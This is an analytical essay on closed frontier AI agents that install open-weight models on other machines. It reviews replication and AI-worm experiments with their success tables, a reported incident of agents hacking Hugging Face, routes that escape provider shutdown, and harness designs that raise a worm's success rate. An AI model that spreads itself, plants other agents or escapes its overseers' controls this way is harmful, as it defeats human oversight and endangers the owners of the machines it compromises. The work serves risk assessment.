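# Closed frontier agents as launchers of open-weight replicas

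## What it means for a closed model to launch another model

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and whoever has the file can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access to the models, so customers send text and get text back. Models available only this way are called closed models. Other developers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Z.ai, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Both kinds can drive an agent, a system that works through a task on its own by running commands and reading the results.

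Since at least 2023, researchers have studied whether an agent could spread from machine to machine without anyone controlling it. An agent built on a closed model normally cannot access its own weights, so it cannot copy them, but it can install a different model.

Suppose such an agent breaks into or rents a server with a graphics processor, the kind of chip that language models need to run at a useful speed. It copies the weights of an open-weight model onto the server and installs an inference server, the program that loads the weights into memory and answers requests to the model. The model can now do little more than complete text. To let the model act as an agent, the first agent adds a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The harness carries out the commands that the model writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. The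 first agent then writes a task for the new model and starts the harness, which keeps running on the server after the first agent's own session ends.

The launcher is the agent that did the installing, and the planted model is the open-weight model it left running, along with its harness and instructions. The planted model is a different model from its launcher, with the launcher's instructions but none of its training, so whatever the closed model's developer did to make that model refuse harmful requests does not carry over. The open-weight model may have had safety training of its own, but Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that fine-tuning (a further round of training on chosen examples) can remove it.

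The hardware needed for a launch is ordinary. Air and colleagues had Claude and GPT agents launch a version of Alibaba's Qwen in a laboratory. Its weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and it runs on two high-end graphics processors that cloud companies rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Smaller Qwen models run on a single older processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

Outside the laboratory, closed-model agents have also controlled other people's machines and used other people's models, which is part of what a launch requires. In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts the best-known public library of open-weight models. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Swarm traces'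 *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an inquiry based on public evidence, puts the number of agents at 700. It reports that they interacted with outside language models on Hugging Face and turned some of its machines into reusable infrastructure. Neither finding amounts to a launch, because sending requests to a model that Hugging Face already hosts involves much less than installing one and leaving it with a task.

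A launch doesn't fit neatly into the usual terms for rogue AI activity. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) counts breaking in and breaking out as things AI systems have already done, and full escape and insider infiltration as still hypothetical. A launch may begin with a break-in or with only a paid account. It ends with an agent running where the closed model's developer cannot reach it, although the closed model itself has not escaped.

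### Three ways for an agent to multiply

People have worried longest about self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. The copy would be exactly as capable as the original, and the developer could no longer switch it off. But frontier models, the strongest of their day, are hard to copy because they are so large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, cites estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters (individual weights) for some of them. At one or two bytes each, that makes a file of 5 to 10 terabytes, some forty to eighty times the size of the Qwen model above. A model that large also needs to run in a data center, whose owners can notice it and shut it down. Watkins, an expert interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*,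 concludes that self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos is not currently feasible because of the resources it would take. That seems right for frontier weights, but it doesn't apply to a frontier model that installs a smaller one.

At the other extreme is a provider-dependent copy, a new agent instance that still calls the closed model through its provider, the company that serves it. Making one requires moving very little data. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became very popular in early 2026, keeps what is specific to one agent in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes, and the rest of the software is free to download. An agent with access to a hosting account can put those files on a small rented server and start a second instance there. The server needs no graphics processor, since the model runs elsewhere. The copy is as capable as the original because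 it uses the same model. But it needs an account and someone to pay for its requests, and either the provider or the hosting company can stop it, the provider by refusing its requests and the hosting company by shutting it down.

This arrangement can turn into planting, because the same text files will work with another model behind them. If the provider closes the account, the copy can switch to a rival provider or to an open-weight model on a machine it can reach. In the second case, it differs from a planted model only in how it got there. An agent trying to persist would usually do better with open weights, since no company can withdraw them. In early 2026, the counterargument was that open-weight models were too poor at long tasks, so an agent needed one of a few commercial providers to function at all, and those providers could cut it off.

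That reply has weakened. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with AI worms, programs that use a model to copy themselves from one computer to the next. In one experiment, according to Nolan, the worm had to spread across a simulated network of eight machines and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller open-weight models managed individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, that the programs had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines asked for no password. These are fair limits on what the test shows about small models spreading on their own. The first two matter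 less when a closed model is the launcher, because a frontier agent then starts the programs and writes their orders, but the lack of passwords remains a weakness in the evidence.

Planting an open-weight model falls between the other two routes in the amount of data it moves. The launcher can copy the weights from a machine it already controls, or the new machine can download them from a public library, in which case the launcher transfers only the harness and the instructions. Afterwards the planted model depends on little besides its machine. CleverHans, a machine-learning security group, built an AI worm that needs only an open-weight model and one local graphics processor. It concludes that a commercial provider's controls, such as refusing service, filtering content and limiting the rate of requests, do not affect such a worm. Only the people who control a planted model's machine can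 switch it off, and they may not know it is there. A public library could take the weights down, but that would only stop new downloads and leave existing copies running.

| | Self-exfiltration | Provider-dependent copy | Planted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must move | The closed model's weights, terabytes for the largest | Text files of some tens of kilobytes, plus a public harness | Open weights, about 119 gigabytes for one mid-sized model, plus harness and instructions |
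| What the new agent depends on | Data-center hardware | The provider's servers, an account and payment | A machine with enough memory and a suitable processor |
| How capable it is | Same as the original | Same as the original | As capable as the open-weight model, usually less than the launcher |
| Who can switch it off | Whoever runs the data center | The provider, or the hosting company | Whoever controls each machine |

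A single design can combine features from both columns. In the CleverHans design, each captured machine with a graphics processor answers requests from lightweight agents on weaker devices. Those agents rely on a stolen inference server much as a provider-dependent copy relies on a company, so cleaning up the server would stop all of them, at least until they found another.

A planted model may also plant others. A model's generation is the number of copying steps between it and the launcher, so the model the launcher installs is generation one, and any model that generation one installs is generation two. The reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, is the average number of further working copies that one planted model makes before someone removes it. The population grows if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one. The launcher's skill contributes directly to generation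 one, but the open-weight model does the copying after that, unless the launcher stays to help.

### Leaving and staying

In the case described at the start, the launcher leaves once the planted model is running. The provider can then ban the account behind the launcher, or withdraw the closed model from the market, but the planted model will keep running. The provider can interfere only during the launch, which can be short. In the tests by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. But because the launcher leaves, it must write its instructions in advance, for circumstances it can only guess at, and the planted model has only its own ability to draw on when it meets an unfamiliar system or a defender who responds.

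A launcher can also keep directing the model it planted. It reads the planted model's reports, corrects its mistakes and sends new orders, so the frontier model supplies the judgment while the open-weight model does the work locally. This arrangement is more capable than leaving the planted model to run alone, but it is also more exposed because the launcher runs on the provider's servers. Every order and report passes through those servers, and the provider can cut the link at any time.

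Closing the account that a closed model runs under stops that model from directing the open-weight model it launched. The open-weight model then goes idle if it acts only on instructions, but keeps working if it has a standing task. The provider therefore cannot conclude from closing the account alone that the incident is over.

Some cases fall in between. A launcher might return once a week, or a planted model might open its own account and send its hardest problems to a closed model. It is probably more useful to ask what would still be running an hour after the provider closed every account involved. Provider-dependent copies would have stopped unless they could switch to another model, but everything planted by a launcher that had already left would still be running.

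### Where the idea comes from

The older idea behind this is "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, defined it in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). On their definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money; turn money or other resources into computing power; install its own weights and scaffolding (their word for a harness) on new systems and improve itself; and recognize when a strategy is failing and try another.

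Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left stealing the weights off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if someone leaked or stole a model's weights, in which case the agent might already have them. A launcher also has weights available, but they belong to another model. It therefore fails the third condition, read literally, because the weights it installs are not its own. But finding a machine, loading weights and getting an inference server to respond take nearly the same skills whichever model is being installed.

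Two of the twelve tasks in the 2023 tests come close to the two routes open to a closed model. In one, an agent built on GPT-4 or Claude had to set up GPT-J, an early open model, on a rented cloud server, using an account the testers supplied. In the other, it had to write a language-model agent that calls OpenAI's service, which is most of what a provider-dependent copy requires. None of the four agents completed either task. On the GPT-J task, the best attempt started a large server and downloaded a relevant code repository, while another agent failed because it had not saved the file it needed to log in. Kinniment and colleagues chose all twelve tasks to be easier than full ARA, and warned that their results put no upper bound on what better agents could do with the same models. The results now serve mainly as a 2023 baseline.

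METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Air and colleagues summarize that post as treating autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. They write that a rogue frontier system would need to exfiltrate or recreate its weights, and mention "model substitution" as one way it might lower that requirement. A launch is model substitution by an agent that never had a copy of its own weights.

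### What a risk assessor has to settle

Weight security means the measures that stop people or AI systems from stealing or leaking a closed model's weights. Part of the argument for it has been that it keeps a dangerous agent from multiplying beyond its developer's control. That part of the argument is somewhat weaker if a closed model can launch an open-weight one. How much weaker depends on the gap in capability between the two models, because the launched model is less capable than the frontier agent whose weights could be stolen.

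Evaluators also have to decide how to score such a launch in a propagation evaluation, which tests whether an AI agent can set up working agents on other machines. If a closed model sets up a working agent by installing Qwen, they could record a success because the agent runs outside the provider's control, or a failure because the closed model has not copied itself. A company that ties its safeguards to the score would respond differently to each result. If Qwen then installs more agents, those later installations reflect Qwen's ability more than that of the model under test.

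Provider-side monitoring covers whatever the company serving a closed model can detect from its own traffic, transcripts and account records. Provider-dependent copies and launchers that stay to direct their planted models both appear in this data, because their requests go to the company. A planted model that never calls back generates no traffic for the provider to examine, so to catch a launcher that leaves, the provider has to recognize the launch as it happens or find it afterwards in the transcripts.

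## Testing whether a closed model can carry out a launch

In the most direct test so far, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, had Claude and GPT agents install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (Qwen3.5-122B) in a laboratory, rather than copies of themselves. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether open-weight models could break into a machine and copy themselves onto it. They added the closed models to estimate how well open-weight models would do once they caught up with the frontier.

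Some press coverage has blurred the difference between the closed-model runs and the Qwen runs. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, names GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 among the models tested and says the successful models copied their weights, though only the Qwen models did so. Min, in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, keeps the two kinds of run separate. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes the closed-model runs as simulated replication, with Qwen standing in for weights that the agents could not get. That description is fair for self-exfiltration, but in a launch the payload is not simulated, because a launcher would install an open-weight model.

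### The task and the measure of success

Each run used two containers (isolated environments on one server that behave like separate computers) connected by a private network. The agent worked from the first container, and the second, the target, ran a web application with a security flaw. In the closed-model runs, Claude or GPT ran on its provider's servers, and the first container held the Qwen weights, a harness and the configuration files.

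The agent received one written instruction and then worked without human help. It had to find the flaw, use it to obtain login details for the target, take control of the machine and get Qwen running there. Its harness provided one tool, a command line, and approved every command automatically. Air and colleagues wrote seven versions of the instruction, which gave different descriptions of the exercise's purpose. Some also changed what the agent was asked to set up and test.

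The researchers tracked each run through eight milestones. Four covered the break-in: finding the web application, getting the login details, logging in to the target, and gaining root, which means full administrative control. The other four covered the installation: finding the model files on the first machine, getting the weights onto the target, starting an inference server there, and getting the model to answer requests. A run counted as a success if the installed model answered.

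A run counted as a success if the closed agent got an open-weight model working on a machine it had broken into. A launch requires slightly more, because the launcher also leaves a harness and a task. The instructions asked the closed agents to set up a harness on the target, and some asked them to try it on a small coding job, but a run could succeed without either. The counts therefore don't measure how often a closed agent left a second agent running. The missing step is probably easy compared with the rest, since a harness is a small program that the agent only has to copy and connect to the local model.

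### Where the runs failed

The table shows results for six closed models and two open-weight models at the main milestones. It leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task, which made up more than half of GPT-5.4's runs.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Full control of target | Weights on target | Server started | Model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
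| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |

Claude agents succeeded in 2 of 36 runs with Opus 4, released in May 2025, and in 29 of 36 with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed in all 132 of their runs, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, succeeded in a third. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4. The change from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 could be chance, but the later increase to Opus 4.6 is much too large for that.

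The six closed models differed little in how often they broke in. Agents gained full control of the target in 264 of 277 runs (95%), and the lowest rate, GPT-5.1's, was 91%. The models differed more in the later steps. Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 37 of its runs and found the model files each time. It transferred the weights in 32 runs and started a server in 26, but only six of those servers answered a request.

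Opus 4 usually failed at an earlier step, and never got the model files onto the target in 27 of the 35 runs in which it found them. Opus 4.6 moved the weights in every run where it had control, but failed to start the server in one run and to get an answer in five. The GPT agents usually failed to start the server. GPT-5 put the weights on the target 20 times but never started a server, and GPT-5.1 started one in 22 attempts. GPT-5.4 started a server in 12 of 29 runs, and all 12 servers answered.

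So a year of progress on this test was mostly progress in systems administration: moving a very large file, installing the right software and getting a model to load on an unfamiliar machine. This limits how far safety training can prevent launches. Although a developer can train its model to refuse to break into computers, it can hardly train the model to refuse to set up an inference server, because customers ask for that every day. Each improvement those customers pay for also makes the model better at the second half of a launch.

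The milestone counts don't show why individual runs failed. Air and colleagues attribute most of the open-weight models' failures in the installation phase to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). They don't regard these as limits of ability. If the closed agents failed for similar reasons, a longer session or a faster network would have raised their scores too, and the older models' near-zero rates would be weaker evidence of inability than they look.

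### How far the open-weight models were behind

Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B, when copying itself, already matches GPT-5.4, since both succeeded in 33% of runs. In these runs, the small open-weight model was much worse at breaking in but better at installing. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of the target in 58% of its runs and completed the installation in 16 of those 28 runs. GPT-5.4 gained control in 94% of its runs and completed the installation in 12 of those 34.

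But Qwen3.6-27B also had less to install. It was installing its own weights, which run on a single older processor, while GPT-5.4 had to install the larger Qwen3.5-122B, which needs two newer ones. A closed agent did the whole job in one session, while an open-weight agent broke in and then started a second agent, with a fresh context, to do the installation. The closed models also used a harness that Air and colleagues had written, while the Qwen models used publicly available coding tools.

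Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-122B at least had the same target and payload. After gaining control, Opus 4.6 got a model answering in 29 of 35 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B did so in 9 of 30. Half of the Qwen runs that reached full control stopped because the first agent never started the second one, a step the closed agents did not have to take. Opus 4.6 was surely better at installing the model, but some of the difference comes from this extra step.

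Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded in 4 of 31 runs and its predecessor of the same size in none of 25, so the open-weight models were also improving between releases.

*Science of Frontier AI Risk Evaluation and Discovery*, a research agenda from the Chinese group Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, recommends tying every claim about replication to a particular model, scaffold (harness), environment, task and budget. Stated that way, the main finding is that Opus 4.6, with a one-tool harness and the Qwen files at hand, got Qwen3.5-122B answering on one poorly defended target in 29 of 36 runs. The experiment supports that claim well, but it is much weaker evidence for ranking closed against open-weight models, because too many things changed at once.

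### An earlier test that handed over the target

A year before, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had tested only the installation step in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They built agents from 32 models and gave each agent the passkey to a service that would allot it a second container. The agent then had to copy its own weights and harness there and start both. Each agent had ten attempts, with a limit of two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the rest. An attempt succeeded if the model server and the agent program were both running in the new container and the agent responded to a greeting. This criterion was stricter than the one in the Palisade runs, which required only that the model answer.

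Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. The best two, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and on a version of Mistral Large, succeeded in 70% of attempts. Both models date from 2024 and are weaker than GPT-5, which in the later experiment put weights on the target 20 times but never started a server.

Differences between the tasks probably explain this. Pan and colleagues' agents copied a complete project folder that already contained a script for starting the model server. The researchers had deliberately removed some entries from the list of required software, so the agents still had to notice that it was incomplete. In the later experiment, the agents installed and configured the server software themselves, for a model about four times the size of Qwen2.5-32B. Pan and colleagues also put a lot of work into their harness, which prompted the model to state what was missing and plan three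 steps ahead. They argue that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported low scores on replication tasks partly because the companies' tests did not draw out what the models could do. GPT-5's score of zero may likewise understate what it can do.

Pan and colleagues left closed models out of their study because a copy would still have depended on the provider. They also considered an agent that installs somebody else's open-weight model, and judged this less severe than self-replication because the installed model could not replicate further.

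That view was reasonable for the payloads in use at the time. By their account, OpenAI and DeepMind had both asked their agents to install Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and METR had used the even older GPT-J. Neither model could have done much as an agent. Qwen3.5-122B, given a harness, broke into a target and copied itself in 9 of 47 runs. Evaluators chose open-weight substitutes because they were convenient and harmless, but now that such a model can be a capable agent, the argument that installing one is the lesser risk is much weaker.

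### What the experiment made easy

The closed agents had the payload ready on the first machine, whereas a real launcher would usually have to download it from a public model repository. Air and colleagues did not plan to test this step, but they found that it is not much of an obstacle. In a minority of the successful runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of using the local copy, although nothing in the instructions suggested it. Opus 4.6 did this most often. The paper gives no count, but these runs come closest to how a closed model would carry out a launch in practice.

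The agents did not have to choose a model, either. Their instructions specified Qwen3.5-122B and included the fact that the target had graphics processors and an internet connection. The target also had enough memory and disk space. A launcher working alone would have to check the target's hardware and pick a model that fits, which is a modest amount of extra work for a frontier model. Finding such a machine is harder. Air and colleagues point out that only a small share of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable processors, and they expect that finding ones that are also open to attack would be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They did not test this, since their instructions gave the agent the target's name and address.

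The break-in target had a single low-difficulty flaw, and once past the login the agent could read the machine's password on an administrator's page. Air and colleagues concede that real applications rarely expose such details, so an attacker would normally need further steps to get from the application to the machine underneath. They also concede that the target had none of the usual defenses, such as a web application firewall, rate limiting or intrusion detection. The paper covers four kinds of flaw, but only the Qwen models faced all four, and every closed-model run was against the same application.

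A test that 95% of runs pass is a poor measure of how good the models are at hacking, and it may also have left out the hardest part of the job. Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the research organization GovAI. They conclude that the bottleneck for such worms is a very powerful exploit, one that works against widely used software, needs no action from a user and gives the attacker high privileges. The cybersecurity experts and forecasters they surveyed broadly agreed that developing such an exploit is much harder than all the other work combined, often by a factor of ten or more.

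This affects a launch less than it affects a worm, because a worm needs a flaw that thousands of machines share, whereas a launcher needs only one machine, such as a badly configured server. The bottleneck is also easing. In Halstead and Righetti's small survey, run between July 2025 and January 2026, the median expert expected AI to put such exploits within reach of many moderately skilled hackers in 2031, and the median forecaster expected this in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos turned out to be much better at developing exploits than earlier models.

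A launcher can also rent a machine instead of breaking into one. The relevant rates are then those after full control, which were 83% for Opus 4.6, 35% for GPT-5.4 and 16% for Opus 4.5. Those runs used a machine known to be suitable, as a rented cloud machine would be. The agent would still need an account and a way to pay, and Air and colleagues did not test whether it could get them. Still, the part of their experiment that outsiders have criticized most has little bearing on renting.

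For the installation half of a launch, the rates are more likely to be too low than too high for the models now in use. Air and colleagues did not tune the harness or the instructions for the task or fine-tune any model for it, and companies have released stronger closed models since March 2026.

### Objections from outside experts

Security specialists who commented on the experiment mostly accepted that it had worked but doubted that it would work elsewhere. Landymore reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks to the *Guardian*. O'Reilly noted that the researchers had planted the flaws, and expected a far less alarming outcome in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. O'Reilly is right about the break-in, and Air and colleagues say much the same. They argue that their contribution concerns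 what follows a successful compromise, and that hacking ability is advancing separately. That seems a fair reply on the question of launches, because the installation results do not depend on how the agent got in.

O'Reilly also objects that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network after every break-in would be very conspicuous, so a skilled attacker would avoid it. Jeff Watkins, the AI officer who told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly copy itself, made a similar point about suspicious traffic on monitored networks. The objection is strongest for a worm that carries its weights from office to office. It is weaker for a launcher that puts one model on a machine-learning server, because Air and colleagues observe that large model downloads are routine there, and it hardly applies to a rented machine. A smaller model would also be less conspicuous to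 transfer, and Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than the model four times its size.

Another complaint was that none of this is new. Watkins called the experiment a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks, and Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, described the result as "a worm with a planner attached". O'Reilly said that malware has copied itself for decades, but allowed that this was probably the first time an AI model had exploited flaws to copy itself to a new server. This is a useful correction to talk of machine life, but it does not reduce the risk of a launch, which was never assumed to require novel techniques. An assessor needs to know whether an agent can put the familiar steps together without a person guiding it, and Opus 4.6 did so in 29 of 36 runs. Casanova-Mazet did think the rate of improvement was new.

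The experts also stressed that the models were following instructions. Air and colleagues agree. They tested whether an agent can carry out a launch when told to, and left open whether one would do so unprompted.

### No closed agent's model was followed further

The paper is best known for its chains, in which a newly installed model attacks the next machine. All of the chains it reports started from a Qwen agent that had copied itself. The closed-model runs ended when Qwen answered on the first target, and no model installed by Claude or GPT went on to install another in the reported runs. The evidence that a closed model's launch could lead to a second generation is therefore indirect.

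There is fairly good indirect evidence that replicas launched by Opus 4.6 could carry out further attacks. Opus 4.6 installed the same weights that Qwen3.5-122B did when it copied itself, and some of Qwen's copies went on to break into further machines. Identical weights should perform equally well whichever model installed them, provided that they come with an equally good harness and clear instructions. The success criterion did not cover whether the closed agents left the harness and instructions in working order. Testing this would take little extra work, because Air and colleagues saved the state of a target after a successful installation so that they could restart it as the next attacker. They could restart one that Opus 4.6 had set up and see whether it breaks into a second target.

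## Estimating how far planted models would spread

A short calculation separates the launcher's effect on the number of planted models from the effect of the planted models' own skill.

### The launcher sets the start and the planted model sets the growth

Suppose the launcher makes A attempts to plant a model, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. On average it leaves Ap planted models, which are generation one. Each of them makes k attempts of its own before someone removes it, and each of those attempts succeeds with probability q. The average planted model therefore makes kq further copies, so kq is the reproduction number. Generation two has Ap × kq members on average, generation three has Ap × (kq)², and so on. If kq is below one, the generations shrink, and adding them all up gives

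expected total = Ap / (1 − kq).

If kq is one or more, the sum has no limit. In practice, growth then continues until the planted models run short of machines.

As an illustration, let A be 100, p be 0.81 (how often Opus 4.6 got Qwen answering in the Palisade test) and k be 5 (an arbitrary choice). The launcher plants 81 models. If q is 0.09, the reproduction number is 0.45 and the expected total is about 147, so the planted models add only 66 to the launcher's 81. If q is 0.33, the reproduction number is 1.65. The first four generations have about 81, 134, 221 and 364 members, and later generations keep growing.

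The total number of models is proportional to the launcher's success rate, p. At q = 0.09, the total would be 60 with GPT-5.4's success rate of 0.33, compared with 147 at a rate of 0.81. But the reproduction number doesn't depend on p, so at the same q, even a launcher that never failed would leave a population that dies out after a total of about 182 models. The launcher can change the reproduction number only by changing q or k, for instance by leaving the models a better harness.

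The number of first installations also affects the chance that all the planted models and their descendants die out. The reproduction number is an average, so a single planted model can still fail in all five attempts. At q = 0.33, the descendants of a single planted model would die out about 23% of the time, even though the population grows on average. If the 81 lineages are independent, the chance that all of them die out is negligible, so above the threshold a skilled launcher makes growth close to certain.

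The calculation assumes every planted model has the same k and q. Real copies would differ, and because they share the same weights, they would tend to fail against the same systems. The calculation is still useful for identifying which measurements matter most, starting with q.

### How often a planted model copies itself

The most direct evidence comes from the chain runs by Air and colleagues, where the success rate at the first hop was 19%. In the second-hop runs, a copy that Qwen3.5-122B had made of itself attacked a new target with a different flaw and succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%). Runs from a third-generation starting point succeeded 6 times in 94 (6%).

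The copies probably did not get worse with each generation. A copied weights file is identical to the original, and the later agents gained full control of the target more often than the first ones, in 94% and 96% of runs against 64%. Most of their failures came during installation. At the second hop, only 57 of the 107 agents with full control started the second agent needed for installation, and only 22 of the 49 that found the model files transferred them. The difference between the success rates at the two later hops, 9% and 6%, could easily be chance. Combined, they give 16 successes in 208 runs, or about 8%.

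These rates leave out refusals. Qwen refused none of the second-hop runs but 327 of the 421 third-hop runs. If refusals count as failures, the third-hop rate falls to 1.4%. An assessor should be reluctant to use the lower figure, because Air and colleagues found that the refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the instruction described the task.

In most of the chain runs, the researchers' software started the next attacker. In others, the installing agent had to launch its successor itself. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 such runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16, or about 6% each, though with so few successes the true rates could be well above or below that.

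The best-known chain used the smaller Qwen3.6-27B on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one instruction to an agent on the first machine and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the second machine, copied itself there and passed on the instruction, and the copies did the same on the third and fourth machines. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes a hop, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working. If each hop succeeds a third of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B's first hops did, three in a row should happen about once in 27 tries. One successful chain therefore proves that chains are possible but gives little idea of how often they would succeed. It also doesn't show accelerating spread, since each model had one target and made one copy.

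In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) report full trials of the CleverHans group's branching worm. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and started a working copy of the agent on 20.4 (62%). The paper's figure of 73.8% for machines taken over is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities found. The longest lineages reached seven generations.

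Most of those 20.4 copies were not full planted models, because only five of the 33 machines counted as having a graphics processor and copies on the rest sent their requests to a model elsewhere. A shared pool also answered requests from copies on those five, because the researchers had only 30 graphics processors for all their trials. Guan and colleagues tested the full installation separately, on machines with real graphics processors, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%).

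These figures give a rough value for q. Attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time, and attempts to install the agent on a captured machine succeeded 88% of the time, so the combined success rate is about 39% for a copy that borrows its model from another machine. If machines with graphics processors are as easy to break into as the others, the rate for a self-sufficient copy is about 30%. That is close to Qwen3.6-27B's first-hop rate and several times the rate in the Qwen3.5-122B chains.

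The final count of infected machines is a poor guide to the reproduction number. A trial that starts with one agent and ends with about 20 copies averages just under one copy per agent, however fast the early growth was. An assessor should therefore use the success rate per attempt, or counts from the early generations, when uninfected machines are still plentiful.

The table applies the illustrative values of 81 first installations and five attempts per planted model to the measured rates.

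| Source of the rate | q | Reproduction number | Expected total | Attempts per model needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, third hop, refusals counted as failures | 0.014 | 0.07 | 87 | 72 |
| Same, third hop, refusals left out | 0.06 | 0.30 | 116 | 17 |
| Same, second hop | 0.09 | 0.45 | 147 | 12 |
| Same, first hop, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1,620 | 6 |
| Guan and colleagues, machines with graphics processors (estimate) | 0.30 | 1.50 | Grows | 4 |
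| Air and colleagues, first hop, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.33 | 1.65 | Grows | 4 |

The expected total is very sensitive to the success rate near the threshold. Roughly doubling the rate, from 0.09 to 0.19, multiplies the total by eleven. The measurements are not precise enough to rule out such a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the second-hop rate runs from about 5% to 15%, which gives totals between about 108 and 324.

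### GLM-5.2 directed copies of a different model

Anthropic's October 2026 study is weaker evidence for a much higher value of q than its success rate suggests, because GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller and older open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the machines it reached. It reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an account of the study on a Chinese financial news site. The machines imitated cheap Android devices and were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server.

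GLM-5.2 therefore acted as a launcher that stays, with Llama as the planted model. The trials show that a large open-weight model can reliably direct this kind of spread under easy conditions, but not what Llama would do if GLM-5.2 disappeared, which is what q measures.

Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on success in the real world because each device had an open port that required no login. Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Gregory Kurtzer wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication at all, and the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register among those who raised similar objections. Kurtzer's objection has some merit for the network test,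 since the model that did the copying was not the model that got copied. But this also makes the test more relevant to launches, where the two models always differ.

### A better harness or better notes can raise q

The Guan worm used an openly available model from 2025 that was small enough to run on one data-center graphics processor, and the researchers did not retrain it. Evaluators had previously judged models of this size too weak for the job. Guan and colleagues argue that such models reason well enough but lack knowledge and lose track of what they are doing. A model might correctly infer that a web server has a flaw but get the syntax of the attack wrong. It might also lose a password it found earlier or keep repeating an approach that has already failed.

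Their harness compensates for each of these weaknesses. It divides the work into eight phases, and an ordinary program checks that the agent has finished each phase before the next begins. Within a phase, the harness sends the model separate requests to make a plan, compare it with what has already failed, choose an action, summarize the result and judge whether there has been progress. Each request contains only the information needed for that step. The harness also stores findings outside the model's limited context and looks up published vulnerabilities when they become relevant. Copies of the agent share their findings.

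The difference was clearest in installation. The model consistently made syntax errors when it had to set up the software on a new machine by itself. After the researchers packaged the routine steps into ready-made tools and left the model to handle any problems, installation reached its 88% success rate. The model still had to write much of its own code to break into machines, and this step remained the weak point. In 66% of the failed exploitation attempts, the agent chose a suitable technique but wrote faulty code.

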